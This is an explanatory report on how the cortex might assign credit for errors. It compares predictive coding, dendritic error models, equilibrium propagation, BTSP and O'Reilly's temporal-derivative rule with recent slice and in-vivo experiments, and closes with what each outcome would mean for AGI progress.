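In the three-neuron network, with its weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the result only partly matches backpropagation. When the output is held at the right answer, 1, the hidden neuron's activity rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. The hidden error settles at 0.29 and the output error at 0.37, compared with 0.48 and 0.60 under backpropagation. The hidden error is 0.8 times the output error in both cases. Both methods also strengthen both connections, but in different proportions: the weight changes (before multiplying by the step size) are 0.29 for each connection, while backpropagation's are 0.48 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

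This scheme has the advantage of needing no control signal, because if nothing holds the output at a target, the errors settle at zero and no weight changes. Its main weakness is that each error neuron must connect to exactly one partner, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence for such pairs in the neocortex. Signals also pass through an error neuron at every layer, so a prediction in a ten-layer network crosses 19 synapses instead of 9.

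Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, propose a version without one-to-one pairs. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, form two populations in each area. Those in layers 2 and 3 represent errors, and those in layer 5 represent the content of what the animal perceives. Signals and errors travel between areas through separate sets of connections, modelled on measurements from the macaque visual cortex. The voltage $u$ of a layer 5 cell is a compromise between its ordinary input and its error input:

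$$C\frac{du}{dt} = -g_{\text{leak}}\,u - g_{\text{rep}}(u-u_{\text{pred}}) - g_{\text{err}}(u-u_{\text{err}})$$

Here $C$ is the cell's electrical capacitance and each $g$ sets how strongly one influence pulls on the voltage. When $g_{\text{err}}$ is small compared with $g_{\text{rep}}$, the cell behaves almost like a neuron in an ordinary network, with a slight push toward lower error. Synapses change continuously, with no separate learning phase, according to the sender's firing rate times a voltage difference in the receiver. Each cell's output depends on both its voltage and how fast that voltage is changing, so it partly predicts the cell's future state. This keeps delays from building up across areas.

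Researchers disagree about whether the cortex has dedicated error neurons. Max and colleagues cite neurons in layers 2 and 3 that respond to mismatches between what an animal expects and what happens, but O'Reilly sees no significant evidence for the segregated circuits that theories based on error neurons require.

### Feedback to distal dendrites

An alternative is to represent the error inside the cell. A pyramidal cell has a long apical dendrite that rises towards the surface of the cortex, and its distal branches, those furthest from the cell body, receive feedback from higher areas. In the dendritic error model that Whittington and Bogacz describe, nearby inhibitory cells learn to predict this feedback and cancel it, which leaves only what they failed to predict:

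$$\delta_l = W_l^{\top}x_{l+1} - W_l^{\top}i_l, \qquad i_l = W_l x_l$$

where $i_l$ is the inhibitory cells' activity. In the three-neuron network, the output is 0.4 before the answer arrives and the inhibitory cell's activity is also 0.4, so the two inputs cancel. If the output then jumps to 1, the apical dendrite initially receives 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48, exactly the error that backpropagation calculates. Synapses elsewhere on the cell could use this signal, perhaps because a strongly excited apical dendrite makes the cell fire a burst of spikes.

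The cancellation works only if the inhibitory cells copy the activity of the layer above. In the model, they do this through another set of one-to-one connections, and ideally the copying is learned before anything else. Max and colleagues, who are promoting a rival theory, report that models of this kind do not scale beyond two cortical areas. The objection is serious because the visual cortex alone has more than two areas.

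### Equilibrium propagation and prospective configuration

Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016), needs no special circuit for errors. The network has an energy $E$, a number that falls as its activity settles, and it settles twice on each example. In the free phase it sees only the input. In the nudged phase a small extra term $\lambda\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error at the output, pulls the output slightly towards the right answer. With $\bar{x}$ for the activity after the free phase and $\tilde{x}$ for the activity after the nudged phase, the weights change by

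$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} - \frac{\partial E}{\partial W}\bigg|_{\bar{x}}\right)$$

For a commonly used energy function, each derivative is minus the product of the activities on the two sides of a synapse. The rule then compares two Hebbian products, one from each phase, and approaches backpropagation as the nudge $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. But a smaller nudge produces a smaller difference in activity, which noise in the neurons could easily mask. The network also has to settle twice, some signal has to mark the phases, and connections in the standard version must be equally strong in both directions.

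*Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) shows that equilibrium propagation, predictive coding and an older method called contrastive Hebbian learning all approach backpropagation as the error's influence on activity becomes very small. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, are interested in what happens when that influence is not small. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity $x^*$ that it should have after learning, and then changes its weights to make that activity more likely:

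$$x^* = \arg\min_x E(x,W), \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}\bigg|_{x^*}$$

Predictive coding did this in the three-neuron example, when the hidden activity moved from 0.5 to 0.79 before any weight changed. Song and colleagues see the mismatch with backpropagation as a different principle of credit assignment, not an approximation error. The drawback is that activity must settle before learning starts, and Whittington and Bogacz note that the number of steps this takes scales poorly to larger networks.

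### Behavioural timescale plasticity

Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) works over seconds and can make a large change after a single event. The trigger is a plateau potential, a long-lasting electrical event in a neuron's dendrites that makes the cell fire a burst. Each recently active synapse carries an eligibility trace, and the plateau sends a signal through the whole cell. The change depends on how much the trace and the signal overlap in time, which can be written as $s$, and on how strong the synapse already is:

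$$\Delta W = (W_{\max}-W)\,p(s) - W\,d(s)$$

where $p$ and $d$ are functions that set the amounts of strengthening and weakening. A weak synapse active near the time of the plateau has plenty of room to grow and strengthens sharply. A strong synapse active a few seconds away from it may weaken. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* puts the window at six to eight seconds on either side of the plateau.

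A window of seconds might also help with slower, error-driven learning. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) models networks in which signals and errors flow continuously, and finds that a synapse changes correctly only if its input and error signal overlap in time. When the input is constant, learning weakens linearly as the error's delay approaches the duration of the stimulus. If a stimulus lasts 50 milliseconds and its error arrives 40 milliseconds late, about a fifth of the learning remains. The model learns robustly only if plasticity runs 10 to 100 times more slowly than the stimuli, which suggests a window of up to a few seconds for typical cortical stimuli.

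BTSP does not explain what causes a plateau in the right cell at the right moment. Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, where input from a neighbouring area seems to act as the training signal. O'Reilly says the corresponding signal in the neocortex remains unclear, and suggests that BTSP quickly retrains the cortex's output neurons for the task at hand, while a slower rule builds the representations those neurons receive as input.

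### O'Reilly's theory

In O'Reilly's theory of that slower rule, the cortex represents each error as a change in activity over time, without error neurons or special dendritic signals. The same neurons first predict what will happen and then register what happened. Their activity changes only if the prediction was wrong, and O'Reilly calls this change the temporal derivative.

The simplest version has an input layer, a hidden layer and a prediction layer, with excitatory connections running both ways between the hidden and prediction layers. The input arrives, activity spreads upwards, and the network settles on a prediction. The actual outcome then sets the activity of the prediction layer. If this activity is higher than it was during the prediction, the extra excitation spreads back down and raises activity in the hidden layer too.

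That rise is approximately the error backpropagation would have calculated. A minus sign marks activity in the prediction phase and a plus sign marks activity in the outcome phase. The hidden neuron's input from below stays the same throughout, so any change in its activity $y$ comes from changes in the neurons $o_k$ above it:

$$y^+ - y^- \approx f'(a)\sum_k w_k\,(o_k^+ - o_k^-)$$

If the feedback weights $w_k$ match the forward ones, the right-hand side is backpropagation's formula for a hidden error. Multiplying it by the sending neuron's activity $x$, averaged over the two phases, gives the change for the connection from $x$ to $y$. The same reasoning gives a change for the connection from $y$ back to $x$. Adding the two expressions produces one rule for both connections:

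$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x^+ + x^-)(y^+ - y^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}(y^+ + y^-)(x^+ - x^-) = x^+y^+ - x^-y^-$$

O'Reilly derived this rule in 1996, and Jang, Flores and colleagues write it as $dW = x^+y^+ - x^-y^-$ in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). The rule changes forward and feedback weights by the same amount, so weights that already match stay matched. It cannot create a missing feedback connection, so it reduces the weight transport problem but does not remove it.

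The rule has an unusual consequence when both neurons fire at either 25 or 50 spikes per second in each phase:

| Prediction phase, then outcome phase | $x^+y^+ - x^-y^-$ | Average Hebbian product $xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 2,500 − 625 = +1,875 | 1,562.5 |
| 50, then 25 | 625 − 2,500 = −1,875 | 1,562.5 |
| 25 throughout | 0 | 625 |
| 50 throughout | 0 | 2,500 |

A simple Hebbian rule would strengthen a synapse most when both neurons fire steadily at 50 Hz, and would not distinguish a rise in firing rate from a fall. O'Reilly's rule strengthens the synapse when firing rises, weakens it when firing falls, and leaves it unchanged when firing is steady, even at 50 Hz. Jang and colleagues found this pattern in slices of mouse hippocampus.

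#### The loop through the pulvinar

A brain has no teacher to supply the outcome, so O'Reilly proposes that the cortex learns mainly by predicting its next sensory input. The prediction and the outcome both reach the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, which lies beneath the cortex and exchanges signals with it. Pulvinar neurons receive many inputs of ordinary strength from layer 6 of higher cortical areas. They also receive a few very strong inputs, sometimes only one, from layer 5 cells in lower areas. Those cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise quiet.

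Between bursts, the layer 6 inputs determine the pulvinar's activity, which therefore represents the higher areas' prediction. When a burst arrives, it overrides those inputs, and the pulvinar's activity becomes roughly a copy of what the lower area is registering. The pulvinar sends each pattern in turn back to the areas that made the prediction, without subtracting one from the other, and the synapses in those areas respond to the change between the two. The primary visual area can train the next visual area in this way, for example. The cycle takes about 200 milliseconds, half for the prediction and half for the outcome. A similar loop through another part of the thalamus, the mediodorsal nucleus, would serve the frontal cortex.

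Whittington and Bogacz also thought that rules of this type would suit sensory prediction, because the next moment's input always arrives. The timing is less certain. The fuller account in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020) tied learning to the alpha rhythm, whose cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, not 200. It also included some BCM-style Hebbian learning to keep the weights under control. The main idea can survive such changes, but they make it harder to say which recording from a living brain would refute it.

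#### Competing kinases

The synapse also has to compare the two phases. A fast-responding chemical signal mostly reflects recent activity, while a slow one also reflects earlier activity, so subtracting the slow signal from the fast one shows whether activity has risen or fallen. O'Reilly suggests that the fast signal is CaMKII, an enzyme that promotes LTP, and the slow one is DAPK1, an enzyme that promotes LTD. Calcium entering the synapse activates both enzymes, which compete to bind to the same receptor.

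Notes that O'Reilly's laboratory published with its software on pkg.go.dev (2022) give a simple version. A signal $m$ follows the calcium level $c$, a fast signal $p$ follows $m$, and a slow signal $d$ follows $p$, with times in milliseconds:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{c-m}{10}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{m-p}{40}, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=\frac{p-d}{40}$$

If calcium follows the firing rate and the synapse starts at rest, the difference $p-d$ after 200 milliseconds is about +7.0 when the rate rises from 25 to 50 and −3.8 when it falls from 50 to 25. Steady firing at 25 gives +1.0, and steady firing at 50 gives +2.1. So two ordinary chemical delays are enough to produce roughly the right pattern, though steady firing strengthens the synapse slightly, which it would not do under the exact rule.

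A harder problem is that each outcome is followed by the next prediction, and a synapse that also responded to that change would learn from a comparison made in the wrong order. The notes describe telling these two phases apart as "a major unsolved problem". They suggest that a synapse makes its change lasting only when activity there goes quiet. If the two neurons it connects are each active a tenth of the time, they are active together only about a hundredth of the time, so a quiet spell would usually follow soon after a burst of joint activity. This could work, but it would fail whenever the quiet spell came at the wrong point in the cycle.

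The chemistry is also largely conjecture. In 2022 the notes called the modelling of DAPK1 "largely guesswork", and in 2026 Jang and colleagues wrote that the molecular basis of their result was yet to be determined. O'Reilly's own paper says that the mechanism would work *if* CaMKII responds faster than DAPK1. The theory therefore has a plausible mechanism for synaptic chemistry but has not yet explained that chemistry, which is one of O'Reilly's three tests.

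### Must the cortex approximate backpropagation?

O'Reilly puts the most weight on the computational test, arguing that the cortex must use something close to backpropagation because no other method has trained systems of comparable power. O'Reilly also thinks it increasingly unlikely that anyone will find a better method after so much research.

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, survey many kinds of network and find that the largest still depend on backpropagation or its close relatives, which supports the claim about machines. But they also point out that today's chips are built for large blocks of identical arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and handle scattered local updates poorly. In the brain, each synapse can change on its own, but moving exact values between distant cells is difficult. A method that performs poorly on a graphics processor might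 work well in the cortex, so the failure of rival methods on computers is weaker evidence about brains than O'Reilly suggests.

There is also a mathematical reason why the argument cannot pick out one theory. For a small change in the weights, the change in the total error $L$ is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L\cdot\Delta W$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest and the one backpropagation calculates so as to move the opposite way. Any rule that reduces the error in small steps must therefore agree with backpropagation at least partly. Predictive coding, dendritic errors and equilibrium propagation all do, and even a reward-based rule can on average, with a great deal of noise. A summary from IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, argues that gradient computation may be "extremely easy and common in nature" and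 can emerge from evolutionary dynamics that never explicitly calculate a gradient.

O'Reilly is probably right that the cortex approximates backpropagation in this loose sense, and the argument is a good reason to doubt purely Hebbian theories. It gives much less reason to prefer the temporal derivative to its rivals, because that choice depends on the circuits and the chemistry, where the evidence is less complete. Prospective configuration also shows that a rule can reduce errors without making the same updates as backpropagation, and some of the differences might be improvements.

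### What it would mean for a warning indicator

If O'Reilly is right, confirming the theory would be a major event in neuroscience but would give engineers little new, because computers already run backpropagation exactly. Discovering how errors reach the right synapses would then be a weaker sign of approaching AGI than it first appears. It would resolve one unknown, but it would also show that the cortex's advantages over current AI, such as learning language from far fewer words, come from something other than the learning rule.

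The cortex may differ from most language models in its architecture. In O'Reilly's theory, activity flows both ways between cortical areas until they settle on a consistent interpretation, so the cortex searches for a good answer every time it perceives something, as well as improving gradually through learning. Most language models have no equivalent within a single pass through their layers. The objective may also differ, since in this theory the cortex predicts its own sensory input about five times a second, while the brain's reward system influences what it attends to. A third possible difference is continual learning. The brain seems to combine slow changes in the cortex with fast ones in the hippocampus and perhaps, through BTSP, in the cortex's own output cells.

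The theory also does not fully explain learning over longer periods. Its rule compares moments about a tenth of a second apart, but a person can learn from a mistake made an hour ago. Artificial networks handle long sequences by storing their past activity and sending errors back through it, but it is hard to see how neurons could keep such a record. A convincing account of how the cortex assigns credit over minutes or hours could therefore be more useful to engineers than proof of the 200-millisecond rule.

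If the cortex uses a rule that learns better than backpropagation, that rule could be the missing part of AGI, and a laboratory that identified it could try it on existing chips within weeks. If O'Reilly is right, the decisive step might instead be a new architecture trained with ordinary backpropagation, which a machine learning team could build without knowing how any synapse works.

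## What have experiments shown about how synapses learn?

Almost every finding about plasticity has one of two weaknesses. In a slice of brain, an experimenter can control nearly everything a synapse receives, but no animal is learning. Experiments on living animals can study actual learning, but the experimenter controls little of the brain's activity and cannot see most of it. The most direct test of O'Reilly's rule so far was done in slices.

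### A test of O'Reilly's rule

Jang and colleagues, including O'Reilly, recorded from single neurons in an area called CA1 in slices of hippocampus from mice 16 to 18 days old. They placed an electrode among the axons that reach CA1 from a neighbouring area, CA3, and used it to stimulate those axons at 25 or 50 Hz. They also injected a weak or strong current into the CA1 neuron, aiming to make it fire at about the same two rates.

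Each run lasted 200 milliseconds. The first half represented the prediction and the second half the outcome. Activity in each half could be low or high, giving four combinations. The team repeated one combination ten times with 400-millisecond pauses, then sent test pulses to see whether the neuron responded more or less strongly than before.

| Prediction half, then outcome half | Change expected under O'Reilly's rule | Response after 30–35 minutes (before = 1) | Cells |
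|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | stronger | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | weaker | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 Hz throughout | none | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 Hz throughout | none | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which indicate how far each average might be off by chance. Dividing the gap between two averages by their combined standard error shows how convincing the gap is. For the rising and falling conditions,

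$$\frac{1.42-0.73}{\sqrt{0.15^2+0.10^2}}\approx 3.8$$

This is a clear difference, since researchers conventionally look for about 2. Both conditions had the same total stimulation, so the order must have mattered. A simple Hebbian rule cannot explain this effect of order.

The comparisons with steady activity are weaker. The rising condition is only about 1.4 standard errors above steady activity at 25 Hz and 1.9 above steady activity at 50 Hz. The 50 Hz comparison matters most because it tests a simpler explanation for an effect of order. A synapse could strengthen according to how high its calcium climbs. Calcium would peak higher when activity rises than when it falls, because the busy second half adds to what is left from the first. But it would peak highest when activity stays at 50 Hz, so that condition should produce the most strengthening. Strengthening there averaged only 9%, which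 favours O'Reilly's theory, but with eleven cells the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% weaker to 27% stronger. For steady activity at 25 Hz, the interval runs from 21% weaker to 45% stronger, which includes the average for the rising condition. The results for the steady conditions are therefore too uncertain to support Jang and colleagues' description of their results as "strongly inconsistent" with Hebbian rules.

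The sending and receiving sides also always changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changes the synapse responds to. This would separate O'Reilly's rule from a close relative, the continuous update rule, in which only a change in the receiving neuron counts. The two rules make different predictions when the sides change separately:

| Sending neuron | Receiving neuron | O'Reilly's rule, $x^+y^+-x^-y^-$ | Continuous update rule, $x\,dy/dt$ |
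|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz throughout | 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | stronger | stronger |
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | 50 Hz throughout | stronger | no change |
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | no change | weaker |

Jang and colleagues could run these conditions with the same equipment, because they control the two sides independently. But their control of the receiving side was imperfect: the neurons often fired less than the chosen currents should have made them, and sometimes produced a sustained rise in voltage with no spikes. The team kept the currents fixed, reasoning that the size and length of the voltage change probably affect the synapse more than the spikes do. If so, $y$ in the rule should stand for voltage, and theorists would have to check that errors still spread through a network of spiking neurons in the right form.

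The theory is mainly about the neocortex, whereas these cells came from the hippocampus. O'Reilly expects the same rule to apply in CA1, but CA1 lacks the loop through the pulvinar that is supposed to supply predictions and outcomes to the neocortex. The experimenters also imposed the rises and falls in activity themselves, so the slices contained no error. The result therefore bears on whether a synapse can respond to a change in activity. Testing whether such changes carry useful errors in a working cortex needs a different experiment. Repeating the test in slices of neocortex, with more cells and the mixed conditions, would be a cheap next step.

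### Plateau potentials in living animals

Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) has much better evidence from living animals. According to Quanta Magazine, in 2014 Jeffrey Magee and two students, Katie Bittner and Christine Grienberger, were studying place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. They were recording from the hippocampus of rodents running on a circular track. Bittner noticed that a cell could start firing at a particular spot after a single plateau potential. When the team triggered plateaus deliberately, the cells then fired at that location 99.5% of the time.

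Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, tested whether a plateau could also move the spot where a cell already fired. They trained mice to run for water on a circular treadmill about 185 centimetres around, with the head held still so that an electrode could stay inside a single CA1 neuron. On a few consecutive laps, they caused a plateau at a second spot, up to 150 centimetres from the first, by injecting current for 300 milliseconds.

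They did this 26 times in 24 neurons, and in most cases the neuron's preferred place moved towards the plateau. The new peak was on average 19.5 centimetres from the plateau. The neuron's voltage rose near the plateau, by an average of 6.7 millivolts at the point of greatest change, and fell around the old place, by 3.9 millivolts. The falls occurred where the mouse had been about two to six seconds before or after the plateau. The rises lasted about 2.2 times as long before the plateau as after it, so the rule gives more weight to what came before the plateau than to what followed. Five recordings of naturally occurring plateaus showed similar shifts.

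CA1 can also learn things other than places this way. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations* (title shortened) describes a 2026 experiment in which mice learned a memory task with odours. Using light to trigger plateau-like events in single neurons led to new responses to odours. But the effect is not universal, even within the hippocampus. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* reports that plateaus in CA3 rarely create new preferred places, and the neuroscientist Daniel Dombeck told Quanta Magazine that his laboratory finds BTSP in some hippocampal cells but not all.

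Plasticity induced by dendritic plateau potentials matters more for AGI if it occurs in the neocortex. Two preprints from November 2025 report that it does, in the large pyramidal cells of layer 5. In *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity*, mice learned about a new rewarded stimulus while the experimenters recorded from a higher visual area. Both natural and induced plateaus changed what the neurons responded to, sometimes from one trial to the next. Rapid trains of spikes did not, which suggests that the plateau itself, not just vigorous firing, triggers the change. When the experimenters inhibited the distal dendrites, where plateaus begin, the population of neurons adapted more slowly.

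The other preprint, *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, covers the primary visual cortex. Plateaus were common there, and a single one could persistently change a neuron's response to visual stimuli. In slices, the same team found that a few pairings of input and plateau could change specific synapses, even when the two were seconds apart. The combination is valuable because the recordings from living animals show changes in a neuron's responses, and the slice experiments link a similar effect to particular synapses.

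However, Mojica Soto-Albors's MIT thesis, *Discovery and characterization of plateau potentials in cortical neurons of awake mice*, recorded from three layers of the same visual area and found that pairing with plateaus left the neurons' spiking output unchanged, unlike in CA1. The difference might come from the cell types, the stimuli or how the experimenters induced the plateaus. In September 2026, *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* still listed whether BTSP operates beyond CA1 as an open question. Some layer 5 cells can probably learn this way, but nobody has established how much cortical learning depends on it.

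A synapse that learns over a window of several seconds does not necessarily follow a new kind of rule. *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* (Dembitskaya, Valtcheva et al., 2026) reports that ordinary spike-timing plasticity can extend to behavioural timescales when neurons fire in irregular bursts, as they often do in living animals. The neurophysiologist Anant Jain, who studies BTSP, isn't sure it should count as non-Hebbian, since Hebb never specified that neurons had to fire within milliseconds of each other. For an engineer, the label matters less than what triggers a plateau in the right cell, which is still an open question.

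### Two rules in one neuron

Theories usually assume that all synapses on a neuron follow the same learning rule. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tested this assumption in the motor cortex of mice and published their results in *Science* in April 2025. As Dolan (2025) describes in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, the mice learned over two weeks to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. The team watched pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 through a microscope, using one fluorescent sensor for glutamate arriving at individual synapses and another for calcium in the receiving cell, so they could track a synapse's input and its neuron's output together.

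Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) compared apical dendrites with basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body. Synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as a Hebbian rule would predict. Most of the strengthening came in the first days of training. The team then blocked some neurons from firing. According to the abstract, this reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but did not affect plasticity on the apical ones.

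The blocking experiment makes the difference between the two kinds of dendrite convincing, because it is hard to see how a single rule could produce the result. Komiyama's claim in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the discovery "fundamentally changes" how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment goes too far. Neither activity in neighbouring synapses nor the neuron's firing is enough on its own to show whether the mouse pressed the lever well. If these synapses learn from errors, the errors must affect which inputs are active or when the neuron fires, or must arrive in a form that the sensors did not detect. O'Reilly's theory would allow the first possibility. A synapse that responded to changes over a tenth of a second could still look Hebbian in an analysis that only counted coincidences.

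Researchers also don't know what the clusters of co-active synapses on apical dendrites do. Experimenters have tried to prevent clusters with a drug that blocks a receptor involved in forming them, but the drug also changes how the dendrite processes its inputs. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated a network of neurons with branching dendrites. They trained it to distinguish four classes of input that differed only in which channels tended to rise and fall together. Clusters emerged as the network learned, and shuffling the learned connections made it perform worse. But the shuffle altered more than the clusters, so the simulation did not isolate their contribution, even though every synapse in it was visible.

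### How do neurons find out about errors?

To recognise an error signal in a neuron, a researcher has to know whether more activity in that neuron would improve the animal's performance. Nobody knows this for a lever press, the task Wright's mice learned. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided the problem by choosing for themselves how the neurons' activity would affect performance.

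Researchers chose 8 or 10 layer 5 neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and divided them at random into a plus group and a minus group of equal size. A computer used the difference between the two groups' average activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the plus group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the minus group turned it away. A mouse received sugar water if it turned the pattern to the target angle within 28 seconds. All six mice improved over two weeks, mostly by making the minus neurons less active while the plus neurons stayed about as active as before.

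With this design, a broadcast signal such as dopamine would affect both groups in the same way. A signal tailored to each neuron should affect them in opposite ways, because more activity helps in one group and hurts in the other. Francioni and colleagues looked for the tailored signal in the distal part of each neuron's apical dendrite. Activity there closely follows activity near the cell body, so they worked out the usual size of a dendritic event for a given event near the cell body, and measured how far each dendritic event differed from that size.

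Dendritic events were relatively large in plus neurons when the pattern was moving towards the target, and in minus neurons when it was moving away. This difference between plus and minus neurons appeared in all six mice. It remained when the analysis included only neurons whose activity near the cell body was the same in both periods, so the dendrites carried information that the cell's output did not.

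These signals were faint. A classifier using the dendritic departures of all the recorded neurons could tell successful trials from failed ones with 57% accuracy before the outcome and 63% after it, where guessing would give 50%. A weak signal can still guide learning if it repeats often enough, and calcium imaging may miss much of the signal.

To test whether the signals mattered, the team used light to activate inhibitory cells in layer 1 that act on the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. The team had recalibrated the task with the light on, so the mice did not fail merely because the light put the target out of reach. But the light also made the neurons active less often overall, and it may have disrupted other things that dendrites do. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of learning requires normal activity in apical dendrites, but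 not that it requires the error signals themselves.

*Nature* published a later version in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that it was "the first biological evidence" of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The finding fits theories that put errors in distal dendrites better than it fits O'Reilly's, which needs no separate dendritic signal. But it does not match the standard dendritic theory, because the signals depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking, not on how large it was. Francioni and colleagues also did not measure any synapses, and they leave open whether the signals change synapses or only help the neuron with its current task. They do not know whether the signals come from higher areas, from dopamine or from local circuits. There is therefore still no evidence that errors travel from one cortical area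 to the next and change the right synapses there.

Some circuits may not need tailored signals. *ANN-like Synapses in the Brain Mediate Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes work from Bernardo Sabatini's laboratory at Harvard on a pathway deep in the brain, between the entopeduncular nucleus and the lateral habenula. Learning can usually change a synapse's strength but not whether it excites or inhibits. The neurons in this pathway release an excitatory and an inhibitory chemical together. By changing the balance between the two, a synapse can switch between exciting and inhibiting, much as a weight in an artificial network can switch between positive and negative.

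The experimenters used light to activate these neurons as a cue, and followed it with either water or an unpleasant puff of air. At first the light had little effect on dopamine. After training with water, it raised dopamine, and the mice licked in anticipation. Both effects faded when air puffs replaced the water. In slices the team took afterwards, synapses from mice trained with water did not differ clearly from those from mice trained with air puffs. A difference appeared only when the team restricted the analysis to days on which the outcome had just been reversed. The synapses' average sign also tracked changes in dopamine over roughly the last 20 minutes of training. That is consistent with fast switching, but the evidence would be more convincing if a new experiment found the same pattern with the comparison fixed in advance.

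A broadcast signal could be enough here because habenula neurons always act to lower dopamine. A synapse that excites one pushes dopamine down, and a synapse that inhibits one pushes it up. Each synapse's effect on the output is therefore predictable from local activity, and a single signal that things went better or worse than expected can determine which way the synapse should change. A cortical neuron's effect on behaviour depends on many further connections, so the cortex probably cannot learn this way. Li expects synapses with a fixed sign to remain the norm in most of the brain.

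### Telling rival rules apart

Different learning rules can predict the same recordings. Milstein and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to explain why a plateau weakens some inputs to a place cell. The cell's voltage fell most at the places where it had been highest, and the correlation was strong. One explanation was that high voltage causes weakening. Another was that strong synapses weaken, and the voltage was high because the synapses active at those places were already strong. In an undisturbed animal, strong synapses and high voltage go together, so more recordings of the same kind would not have distinguished the two explanations.

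Milstein and colleagues separated the effects of voltage and synaptic strength by changing only the voltage. While inducing plasticity, they injected current to raise the voltage of silent cells or lower that of place cells. If voltage were responsible, synapses should have weakened more in the cells with raised voltage and less in those with lowered voltage. The direction of plasticity did not depend on voltage or spiking, which left synaptic strength as the better explanation. This result supports the BTSP formula in which weak synapses grow and strong ones shrink. The team fitted that formula to their recordings and then tried it in a network model, but they had to infer synaptic strengths from the voltage at the cell body.

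This result and Jang and colleagues' result both come from CA1 neurons, and they appear to contradict each other. In one, the receiving neuron's voltage does not affect the direction of change, while in the other, a rise or fall on both sides of the synapse decides it. Jang and colleagues propose that the same cells use both BTSP and O'Reilly's slower rule. This is plausible, since Wright and his colleagues found two rules in one cortical neuron. But the proposal also makes theories harder to refute, because a defender can attribute an awkward result to the other rule. An experiment would need to find the conditions that switch a cell between the two rules.

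Another approach is to infer the learning rule from the activity of a whole population of neurons. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) tested this on artificial networks, where they knew which rule was used. They trained many networks with different rules, including feedback alignment, and recorded summary statistics of the weights and activities during learning. They then trained classifiers to identify the rule from those statistics. The classifiers could distinguish the rules, even in network designs that were not in their training data. Activity statistics were more reliable than weight statistics when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units. Nayebi and colleagues concluded that recordings from several hundred neurons, repeated at intervals during learning, might be enough to identify the rule.

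If this carried over to brains, neuroscientists could learn a lot about the rule without measuring a single synapse. Recording several hundred neurons over weeks is feasible, and Francioni and colleagues tracked the same cells for 14 days. But a classifier can only choose among the rules it was trained on. If the cortex uses a rule nobody has thought of, the classifier will still return the nearest match, perhaps with high confidence. Real neurons also differ from artificial ones in ways that could hide a rule's signature or imitate one. The method would be most persuasive if it first identified the rule in a simple biological circuit whose rule was already known from other methods.

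Experiments in which researchers invent the task can narrow the choice further. The opposite signals in plus and minus neurons count against a purely broadcast signal, but Francioni and colleagues note that they could fit either a relative of backpropagation or target propagation, in which a neuron receives a signal of what its activity should have been rather than an error signal. Researchers could move a neuron from the plus group to the minus group halfway through the experiment. A teaching signal should then reverse in that neuron, and the speed of the reversal would help show where the brain computes the signal.

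### Following synapses through learning

The most useful data would come from tracking many synapses in one animal from before it begins a task until it has mastered it. For each synapse, researchers would need to know which neuron sends the signals, how strong the connection is from day to day, what both cells are doing at each moment, and what teaching signals arrive. No current method provides this. Li notes that nobody can directly measure synaptic strengths in a living animal. The Harvard team had to train its mice first, then cut brain slices and activate the same population of synapses with the same light, so it got one measurement per animal, after the learning was over.

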